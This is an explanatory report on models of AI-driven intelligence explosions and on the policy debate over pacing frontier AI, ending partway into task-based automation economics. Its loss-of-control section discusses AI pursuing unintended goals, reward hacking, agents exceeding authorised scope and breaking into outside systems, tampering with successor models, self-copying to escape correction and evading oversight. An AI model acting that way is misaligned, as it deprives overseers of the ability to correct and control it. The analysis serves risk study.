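Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, that factor is about 0.933, and the doublings take 4 months, 3.7 months, 3.5 months and so on. These add up to 4/(1 − 0.933), or about 60 months, so the equation has a singularity after about five years. If β is 0.75, the factor is about 1.11, so each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no singularity.

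| Years after AI takes over the research | β = 0.5 (returns of 1.2) | β = 0.6 (returns of 1) | β = 0.75 (returns of 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times as efficient | 8 times | 7 times |
| 3 | 10,000 times | 512 times | 97 times |
| 5 | none: infinite just before year 5 | 33,000 times | 650 times |

The three cases look almost the same after one year. No one can measure efficiency exactly, so an outside observer would find it very hard to tell a ninefold gain from a sevenfold one. By the time the difference was obvious, most of the acceleration might already have happened.

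In the fading case, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, but progress is still fast. Efficiency rises 650-fold in five years, nearly as much as the 700-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2.

The returns to research, λ/β, determine whether growth accelerates, but they can't alone determine when the singularity comes. The returns are about 1.2 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.83 and when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, but the singularity comes after about three years in the first case and nearly ten in the second. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much AI researchers would duplicate each other's work, as well as the ratio.

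### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson do this for computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient per year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This gives returns of about 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson say readers should treat with great caution.

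Their most relevant figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studied image recognition between 2012 and 2022 and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for learning Atari-style games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

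Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which might double the returns. New abilities might double them again, because the data only cover doing the same things with less compute. After these adjustments, their best guess is about 1 to 4.

The guess falls to between 0.5 and 2 if compute is fixed. Compute grew enormously over the period the data cover, and researchers may have found better algorithms largely because they could run more and bigger experiments. Each increase in hardware scale may also have made new, easy discoveries possible. But better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less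 than a thousandth of the compute.

The adjustments are guesses, and they are larger than the gap between most of the measured values and 1, so the range of 0.5 to 2 is not a measurement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a similar view from estimates for vision, game-playing and language models. These estimates put a lot of probability on returns above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1, and they rely on very imperfect measures of research effort and progress.

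Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden separately estimated a value of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Forethought acknowledges that both analyses draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

The returns must eventually fall to zero as software nears its limits, though Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, see no good reason to place those limits just above human level. They also point out that the returns are more likely to exceed 1 if AI takes over the research soon, before people have made most of the easier discoveries.

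### The size and speed of a software explosion

The 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one comes from Davidson and Houlden's model. According to the abstract of their paper for Forethought, the model combines the returns, the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and the distance to the limits of software.

The initial speed-up could be large because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Duplicated effort would reduce the gain further. At λ = 0.6,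 a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 16 times as fast. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is more cautious, with the doubling time falling from six months to one or two months.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns. Eth and Davidson start from a doubling time of one month and, for simplicity, ignore duplicated effort. With returns of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as good in less than a year. With returns of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to less than three months. Progress would hit some limit before then, but possibly only after enormous gains.

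As the example with returns of 0.7 shows, an intelligence explosion can be more likely than self-sustaining acceleration. If AI makes research much faster at the start, several years of progress can happen in one year even though the pace is already falling. Forethought puts the chance that software progress would accelerate after full automation at only about 50%.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the effect of three years of AI progress happening in one. The number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled every year. With three years of those gains in one, a company that started with ten million digital workers would end the year with about 270 million on the same chips, and the workers would also be smarter.

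### Chips and robots

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and handle the mining and transport behind them.

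| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate alone | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, or 14 using all the sun's energy |

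Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The percentages are rough judgements, and they assume that regulation, conflict and other human factors don't interfere.

The evidence is stronger for the slower loops. For chip technology, Forethought starts from historical returns of about 5. It lowers them to 3 because some of the spending went on equipment rather than thinking, then roughly doubles them because better chips also allow companies to train smarter models. Finally, it lowers the result to perhaps 4 because the easy discoveries have already been made. The estimate would have to be badly wrong for the true value to be below 1. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so returns start at about 1, and any improvement in robot design raises them. Scarce raw materials could lower them, though historically innovation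 has more than made up for scarcity.

The loops also strengthen each other. Suppose that doubling research labour eventually improves software and chips by a factor of 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.5, each. Either loop alone would fade, but together they multiply the number of AI researchers by 2<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 2.3. This is more than the original doubling, so progress accelerates. In general, the returns of the loops add, which is why Forethought gives a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops.

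Evidence that software alone can't sustain acceleration would not rule out an intelligence explosion. The explosion would probably come later and build up more gradually, because factories would have to be built first.

### Money as a feedback loop

AI automation can also speed up research by raising economic output, because part of the extra output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this effect together with a second one, in which a discovery in one research sector can make research in another more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two effects together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

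Human history offers a partial precedent. Larger populations produced more food and more inventions, which supported still larger populations. According to Forethought, the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer produced proportionately more researchers. AI could restore this link, because a company with more income can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. But the precedent shows that a feedback loop can stop for reasons other than physical limits.

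Some evidence suggests that the financial loop is already working. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies increase their compute three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue grows four- to fivefold, as we would expect if each chip became more profitable as models improved. But revenue also grows because many customers are using AI for the first time, and that can't continue forever.

A simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years. It assumes that AI does all software research, that automation in the other sectors is only 5%, and that the effects of automation follow recent trends in AI progress.

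The 5% assumption is the most striking, since it suggests that an explosion doesn't require robots to take over the economy. But the assumption that AI can do 100% of software research matters more. The six-year forecast applies only if AI can already do this, and the simulation doesn't predict when, or whether, that will happen. There is also little direct evidence on how strong the financial loop is. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a related condition in September 2026 and list estimating it with economic feedback as future work.

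### The time each generation takes

Because the Jones equation raises A to a fixed power, it leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In Ord's example of such growth, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another, so Ȧ = A log A. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, it passes 500 after one year, 24 million after two and 10<sup>20</sup> after three, but it never becomes infinite.

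This example alone wouldn't matter much, because Ord accepts that few equations of this kind lie between exponential growth and a singularity, and that a little duplicated effort could push growth out of that range. His more important correction is to the Jones equation's treatment of progress as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the AI researchers better. Researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

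Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how short the generation time can get than on how much each generation adds. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there can be no singularity, even if the improvement per generation grows astronomically. Only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If generation times halve each time, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment, adding the same small amount in each generation is enough for a singularity.

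Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but a better method for training large models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

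Eth and Davidson are more optimistic that training time can be shortened. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, they point out, a company could use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to make the model ten times as large. Repeating this would keep shortening training, so they expect retraining to delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. They don't show that the process could continue indefinitely, but a software explosion wouldn't require that.

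A minimum generation time removes the singularity but still leaves an extremely large intelligence explosion, as the worked example shows in the case with returns of 1.2. If a generation takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency, the minimum has no effect until the time per doubling falls to a month. That happens after 20 doublings, when three years and nine months have passed and efficiency has risen a millionfold. Efficiency then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it approaches some other limit.

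Ord expects growth to follow roughly this pattern. It is exponential at first, at a rate set by the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the self-improvement loop, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related conclusion using a number like the k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. He divides the research productivity that a small improvement in AI adds by the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder to find. The threshold is again 1. For the Jones equation with AI labour, Burtsev's number is λ/β. At 1.2, an extra gain can grow by at most 20% per development cycle, no matter how many researchers or chips a company has. More resources speed up progress only until the company is waiting for its next model.

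Burtsev also shows that an estimate based on a single company's internal research can be misleading, because it misses the effects laboratories have on each other. An improvement at one laboratory helps others, whose discoveries later help the first, so the number for the whole industry could be above 1 even if each laboratory's number is below it.

Both papers imply that a singularity would be hard to recognise in advance. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never produce a singularity if that pattern continued. Ord argues that returns above 1 over a limited period are evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because returns may change at higher levels of capability.

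### More workers or smarter ones

Most of these intelligence explosion models describe AI systems that already do research as well as people and then become cheaper to run, not systems that become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more useful.

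Tadepalli raises a problem that points the other way. If research labour is just the number of AI systems multiplied by their speed, enough weak researchers can replace a great one. Some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since a thousand students could run a thousand experiments without choosing any of the right ones.

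Whether the models underestimate or overestimate self-improvement therefore depends on how good the automated researchers are at the start. If they match the best people in the field at everything, running more copies adds useful labour, and any gain in intelligence adds to that. If they match only an average researcher, the Jones equation will overestimate what millions of them can do. Ord adds that even unlimited compute might not help with work whose results are hard to score, since much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Choosing a research question worth a year's work is one example of work that is hard to score.

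## From rapid progress to loss of human control

The growth equations describe how fast AI improves and leave out who controls it. If automated researchers did what their employers wanted, and the employers could stop them at any time, ten years of AI progress in one year would be enormously disruptive, but people would still be in charge. An argument that an intelligence explosion leads to loss of human control needs further premises, usually these four:

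1. AI systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
2. Oversight and safety research will not speed up as much as AI capabilities.
3. A small lead in AI will become a decisive one, so nobody else can stop the leader.
4. People will not be able to correct their mistakes afterwards.

Someone can expect an intelligence explosion and still doubt that humans would lose control. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. But people could lose control even if some of the premises are false, for example by gradually handing influence to AI without an explosion.

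### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), describes two ways this can go wrong. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing. One system meant to win a boat race was rewarded for collecting points, so it steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing. In other cases the score is right, but the system learns a goal that matches the score only during training. A system that had to gather apples and avoid monsters learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting them in places with no monsters.

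These mistakes are harmless in a game but could be dangerous in a very capable system, because money, computing power and not being switched off help with almost any goal. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to rent more computers. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is the usual reason people expect AI systems to seek power.

Critics reply that future systems will have particular goals shaped by human intentions and training data, so what would be useful for most possible goals matters little. Bales and colleagues accept that the argument needs to say more about which goals are likely. Eric Drexler argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind. But goal-directed systems are useful, and companies already have teams of AI agents working on research tasks that would take people hours or days. Pursuing an assigned task for a day is still very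 different from having a lasting goal of one's own.

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company exceeded their authorised scope during tests, and some broke into outside organisations' systems. These incidents show that capable models still behave in unintended ways. They are weaker evidence that models have lasting hidden goals, because an agent can overstep its limits while trying to do its assigned task.

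Peter Salib argues that an AI with its own goals might not want to build a better successor, because it couldn't be sure that the successor would share them. This might stop an AI from improving itself by choice, but it offers less protection when a company orders its AI systems to build the next model. An AI with unintended goals would then have a reason to pass them on to that model, and Chan and colleagues worry about this kind of tampering.

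### Oversight and safety research

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

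Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. If 2,000 people had to supervise 2 million AI researchers, each person would oversee a thousand and could give each one 29 seconds of an eight-hour day. At the central estimate, it would be 3 seconds. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* also tries to estimate how much research people would have to supervise.

People would therefore have to use AI to supervise AI. Chan and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to do this reliably, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. They also expect people who no longer do the research to lose the expertise they need to spot problems.

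But AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves have already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. If an explosion made both safety and capabilities research ten times as fast, the balance between them would stay the same.

Whether this happens depends on how much of each kind of research still needs people. Suppose people have to do a fifth of safety research but only a twentieth of capabilities research. Even if AI did everything else instantly, safety research could become at most 5 times as fast, while capabilities research could become 20 times as fast. If the shares were reversed, safety research could speed up more. So the bottlenecks that sceptics expect to slow an explosion could also make one more dangerous, if they slow safety research more than capabilities research.

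Nobody has measured either share well, but safety research probably has the larger one. Researchers can use test scores to tell whether a training method is better, but it is much harder to score how a system would behave in a situation nobody has tested, or whether it behaves well only because someone is watching. If the AI doing the research has unintended goals, there is also very little reason to trust its judgement of its successor's safety.

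Some protective work also has to happen outside computers. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in cybersecurity to speed up together, since both are mostly digital. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

### Decisive leads and lasting mistakes

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months can become a much larger lead in capability. Research that Chan and colleagues cite puts the best open AI models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. If efficiency doubles every six months, a leader four months ahead is 1.6 times as efficient as its rival. If both progress ten times as fast and stay four months apart, the gap equals forty months of progress at today's rate, and the leader is about 100 times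 as efficient.

Rivals might not stay four months behind, though. They can copy published ideas, hire the leader's staff or steal the model itself, and theft would close most of the gap at once. An efficiency advantage also doesn't immediately give anyone power over the physical world, because new weapons need testing and factories. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a domain where a modest military lead could become decisive, which is plausible because cyberattacks consist mainly of software.

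A decisive lead also doesn't have to involve loss of control. If the leading AI obeys its owner, the owner becomes dangerously powerful but can still correct the AI. And AI systems could escape control without any one of them being far ahead. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so many cooperating systems could gain power through their numbers, and that people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control an army's drones. A takeover by a single system therefore requires the third premise, but other kinds of takeover don't.

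The fourth premise matters more. Companies can correct most mistakes today by retraining a model or withdrawing it. These fixes would no longer work if a model had copied itself onto computers that its makers don't control, or if it behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. Rapid progress also makes correction harder. If a flaw takes six months to notice and a new generation arrives every year, the flaw has probably reached one successor at most. With a new generation every month, it could have reached six, and each might have helped to train the next.

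Even then, the flaw would be irreversible only if nobody could restore an older model or shut down the computers. A system that depends on a few large data centres is easier to stop than one that has spread across the internet. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends partly on where people choose to run AI systems and what they allow those systems to access.

### The September 2026 warning

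The paper by Chan and colleagues has more than twenty authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. But it is striking that senior people at two leading AI companies want governments to be able to constrain those companies' research.

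The argument has three steps:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI R&D, and the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and bottlenecks.
2. Highly capable or superhuman systems appear very quickly, and people probably put them to use.
3. Society has too little time to adapt, people may lose control of the systems, and checks on power may fail.

For the first step, the paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which implies returns of about 1.4. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ above 1 is odd, because duplicated effort should keep it below 1. With the same returns and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

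Several of the dangers in the last step would remain even if AI had no unintended goals. Terrorists could use an obedient system to design a biological weapon before defences were ready. A government could use one to break into its rivals' computers, and the rivals might attack first if they saw this coming. Officials or executives with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate important decision-makers. In the longer run, a leader whose state runs on AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

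The paper is cautious about how likely any of this is. AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, giving people more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the technologies that AI invents. Advances might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power. The paper bases its case for acting now on the size of the stakes and gives no probability for loss of control. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, also reports that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain.

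The paper first proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, an arrangement the paper compares with the supervision of nuclear plants and banks. Governments could also require companies to run risky AI research on isolated networks and prepare ways to pause it.

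The boldest proposal is to limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, calls this a "speed limit". The limit would address the second premise directly by giving overseers time to catch up. But it would need an agreed unit of AI capability, and none exists. A company could also keep within a limit on test scores while its models improved at things the tests didn't cover. The paper itself warns that a government could use such powers to slow every company except its favourite.

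### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

If weaker AI transforms the world before anyone builds a system capable of taking over, people will have some time to react. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that this was likely. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output, the total value of goods and services produced, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

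The test is more precise than Bostrom's categories of slow, moderate and fast takeoff because, as the research group AI Impacts notes, the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and often nearly as useful. He therefore expected AI that could raise world output by 50% in a year to arrive years before AI that could double it.

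*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* shows that history mostly supports him. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some ways and improved through many small inventions. Aircraft appeared suddenly, but few people had been working on flight. Nuclear weapons were also a sudden advance, because a chain reaction doesn't happen until many parts are in place. Far more people and money go into AI than went into early aircraft, so a sudden jump in AI would probably require a threshold like the bomb's.

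Yudkowsky thinks AI self-improvement would lead to a sudden jump in capability, because it would take an unlikely coincidence for it to neither stall nor accelerate rapidly. He also points out that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with similar brains. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies try to make every AI system useful. He also argues that weaker AI can improve itself, only more slowly. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research but can't do all of it, which supports his last point.

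But gradual progress can be very fast. Both sides expect rapid progress once AI reaches the human level and disagree mainly about what happens before then. In a gradual takeoff, human-level AI may arrive sooner, because weaker systems speed up the research that leads to it. Christiano himself saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

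World output may also be a poor warning sign. If it were on course to double in four years, it would be 41% larger after two. Governments would notice, but they might have only about two years left before output started doubling annually. There might be no warning of this kind if a company used its best systems mainly for its own research. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to look fairly ordinary until an AI kills everyone. Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect warnings, but some will have to come from inside AI companies.

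### Four ways to avoid catastrophe

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead by asking how humanity could survive. They reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each of their four "survival stories", one of these premises is false.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it suggests doing |
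|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard | Rapid progress, with much talent and money behind it | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone must agree, though each country gains by continuing | Use accidents to build support for a ban |
| Alignment | The AI's goals keep it from destroying us | Conflict over resources and over human control of AI | Make peaceful coexistence attractive to AI |
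| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

Here "survival" means that humanity avoids extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It includes a world in which AI holds political control but leaves people free in their private lives. If people couldn't correct or replace that AI, they would still have lost control, so avoiding catastrophe is easier than keeping control.

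The difficulty of oversight is easy to underestimate. If safeguards had a 1% chance of failing each month, the chance of at least one failure in ten years would be about 70%. That would be damaging but tolerable if people could recover from each failure, and catastrophic if the first failure were final.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these four stories to rule out any significant risk. This claim is too strong if the stories are independent, because catastrophe would require all four to fail. An optimist who gave each story a 70% chance of being true would put the risk of catastrophe below 1%.

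However, the stories are unlikely to be independent. Competition between countries makes a ban harder and encourages companies to rush their safety tests. An intelligence explosion would undermine several stories at once, since it would break through a technical plateau, leave less time to negotiate a ban and require better oversight sooner. This may be the best reason to think speed is dangerous in itself, because protections that could fail separately in a slower world would be more likely to fail together.

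### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown now, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

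Each company would lose ground by slowing down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing AI development.

That month, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company, setting common standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and eventually coordinating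 with authoritarian governments.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can make the other steps easier by showing each company whether its rivals are keeping their promises, but they don't slow AI development by themselves.

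In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown on terms set by the leading companies could protect their position, whatever their motives.

Governments have been less willing to slow down. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. In August, the White House was preparing a framework for vetting new models before release, but the journalist Emily Forlini (2026) reported that it would be voluntary and its details secret.

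The US government has already shown that it can hold models back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities. These measures limited who could use finished models, but slowing an intelligence explosion would also require rules on companies' internal research.

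*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Their disagreement is largely about the fourth premise. Careful companies will still make some mistakes, and Amodei's approach can work only if people can correct the serious ones.

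## How task-based models of automation work

A machine's intelligence doesn't appear in task-based models. Only its output on each task and its cost matter.

### From routine tasks to a movable cut-off

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that save labour but need more capital. In the model, a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the workers it would replace. If a machine costs $20,000 a year and does one person's work, a firm will buy it where workers earn $40,000 a year but not where they earn $5,000. Labour-saving machines therefore spread only in countries with high productivity, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

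In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) revisit this model and explain that automation also raises wages in the tasks that people keep, because they work with more capital. Higher wages then make more machines worth buying. But the model fits history badly in two ways. In the model, labour's share of income eventually falls to zero, whereas in real economies it has stayed near two thirds for long periods, with some decline in recent decades. The model also leaves no room for growth beyond what extra capital and labour can explain.

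Zeira's model didn't specify which tasks machines would take over. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 followed punched cards to weave patterns. Bookkeeping is largely routine. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but these tasks aren't routine because nobody could write down the rules for doing them.

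In their model, computers can fully replace people in routine tasks, and computing gets cheaper every year. Employers won't pay people more for routine work than a computer would cost, so wages for that work fall too. Some workers move to non-routine tasks, where cheap computing makes them more productive. A lawyer with a better search tool, for example, can do better legal research.

To test this, Autor and colleagues combined US government descriptions of what each occupation involves with employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and the shift was largest in industries that computerised quickly. The researchers estimate that this shift explains 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates after 1970. This is fairly good evidence that computers changed the mix of tasks, but it isn't experimental. The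 researchers acknowledge that a proper test would need a second economy in which computers had stayed expensive.

The line between routine and non-routine tasks didn't last. In 2003, the three economists wrote that non-routine tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". Machine learning has since removed much of the need for explicit rules. A program can learn to recognise skin diseases from many thousands of labelled photographs, even though no doctor can fully explain how they recognise one. Software now reads handwritten cheques, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic.

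A line based only on what machines can do also leaves out cost. Some robots can fold laundry, but people still fold nearly all of it because human labor is cheaper. More recent models therefore replace the fixed line with a cut-off that depends on the relative productivity and cost of workers and machines.

### Assigning tasks to people and machines

The modeller first orders the tasks by how productive machines are at them compared with people. Each task then goes to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. In an insurance office, for example, an hour of a person's time might cost $20. The table shows the cost of having a machine do what a person does in an hour.

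| Task | Machine's output per hour compared with a person's | Cost if machine time is $60 an hour | Cost if machine time is $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up payments | 50 times | $1.20 | $0.40 |
| Sorting claims | 10 times | $6 | $2 |
| Checking claims for errors | 4 times | $15 | $5 |
| Settling disputes | 1.5 times | $40 | $13.33 |
| Comforting bereaved customers | half | $120 | $40 |

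When machine time costs $60 an hour, the machine does the first three tasks. People still settle disputes, because the machine is only 1.5 times as fast as a person at that task and costs three times as much per hour. In general, a task goes to the machine if the machine's relative output is greater than its relative cost. If machine time falls to $20, the machine settles disputes too. If machine time instead stayed at $60 and wages fell to $10, it would be cheaper for people to check the claims.

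The example makes two simplifications common in the literature. It assumes that firms automate a task as soon as it can be automated, though in practice they may take years. It also assigns each task entirely to either people or machines, a simplification that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes. In reality, a person and a machine often share a task.

When the cut-off moves, workers lose some tasks, which economists call the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, which raises demand for the work people still do. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, calls this the productivity effect. Automation can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on which effect is stronger.

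Suppose an economy always divides its spending equally between ten tasks, and people do six of them. Wages are then 60% of income. If machines take over one more task, the share falls to 50%, so total wages fall unless output grows by at least 20%. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces won't raise output nearly that much. The machines that harm workers most may therefore be those that are just good enough to replace people but don't make anything much cheaper.

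New tasks can offset the loss. If two tasks appear that only people can do, people do seven of the twelve tasks, and wages recover to 58% of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect in their 2019 paper. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth. They inferred the changes in tasks from industry totals, so the result depends on the model being roughly right.

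New tasks won't necessarily keep up with automation, but *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) gives one reason they might. Automation makes labour cheaper, so inventors have less reason to automate further and more reason to create tasks that use labour. This can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. But if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task.

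Nakamura and Zeira reach the more hopeful result that unemployment caused by automation shrinks towards zero. In their model, firms keep buying new machines only if wages stay high, and wages stay high only if new jobs appear faster than machines replace old ones. However, they assume that labour's share of income will never fall to zero. Anyone who worries that AI will eventually do nearly all work would reject that assumption.

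### When machines are better at everything

People could still have useful work even if machines were better at every task. For example, an office might have one machine and one employee. In an hour, the machine can translate 60 pages or answer 12 calls, and the employee can translate 2 pages or answer 6 calls. The office must answer 12 calls an hour and wants to translate as many pages as it can.

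| Arrangement | Calls answered | Pages translated |
|---|---|---|
| Machine answers every call, employee does nothing | 12 | 0 |
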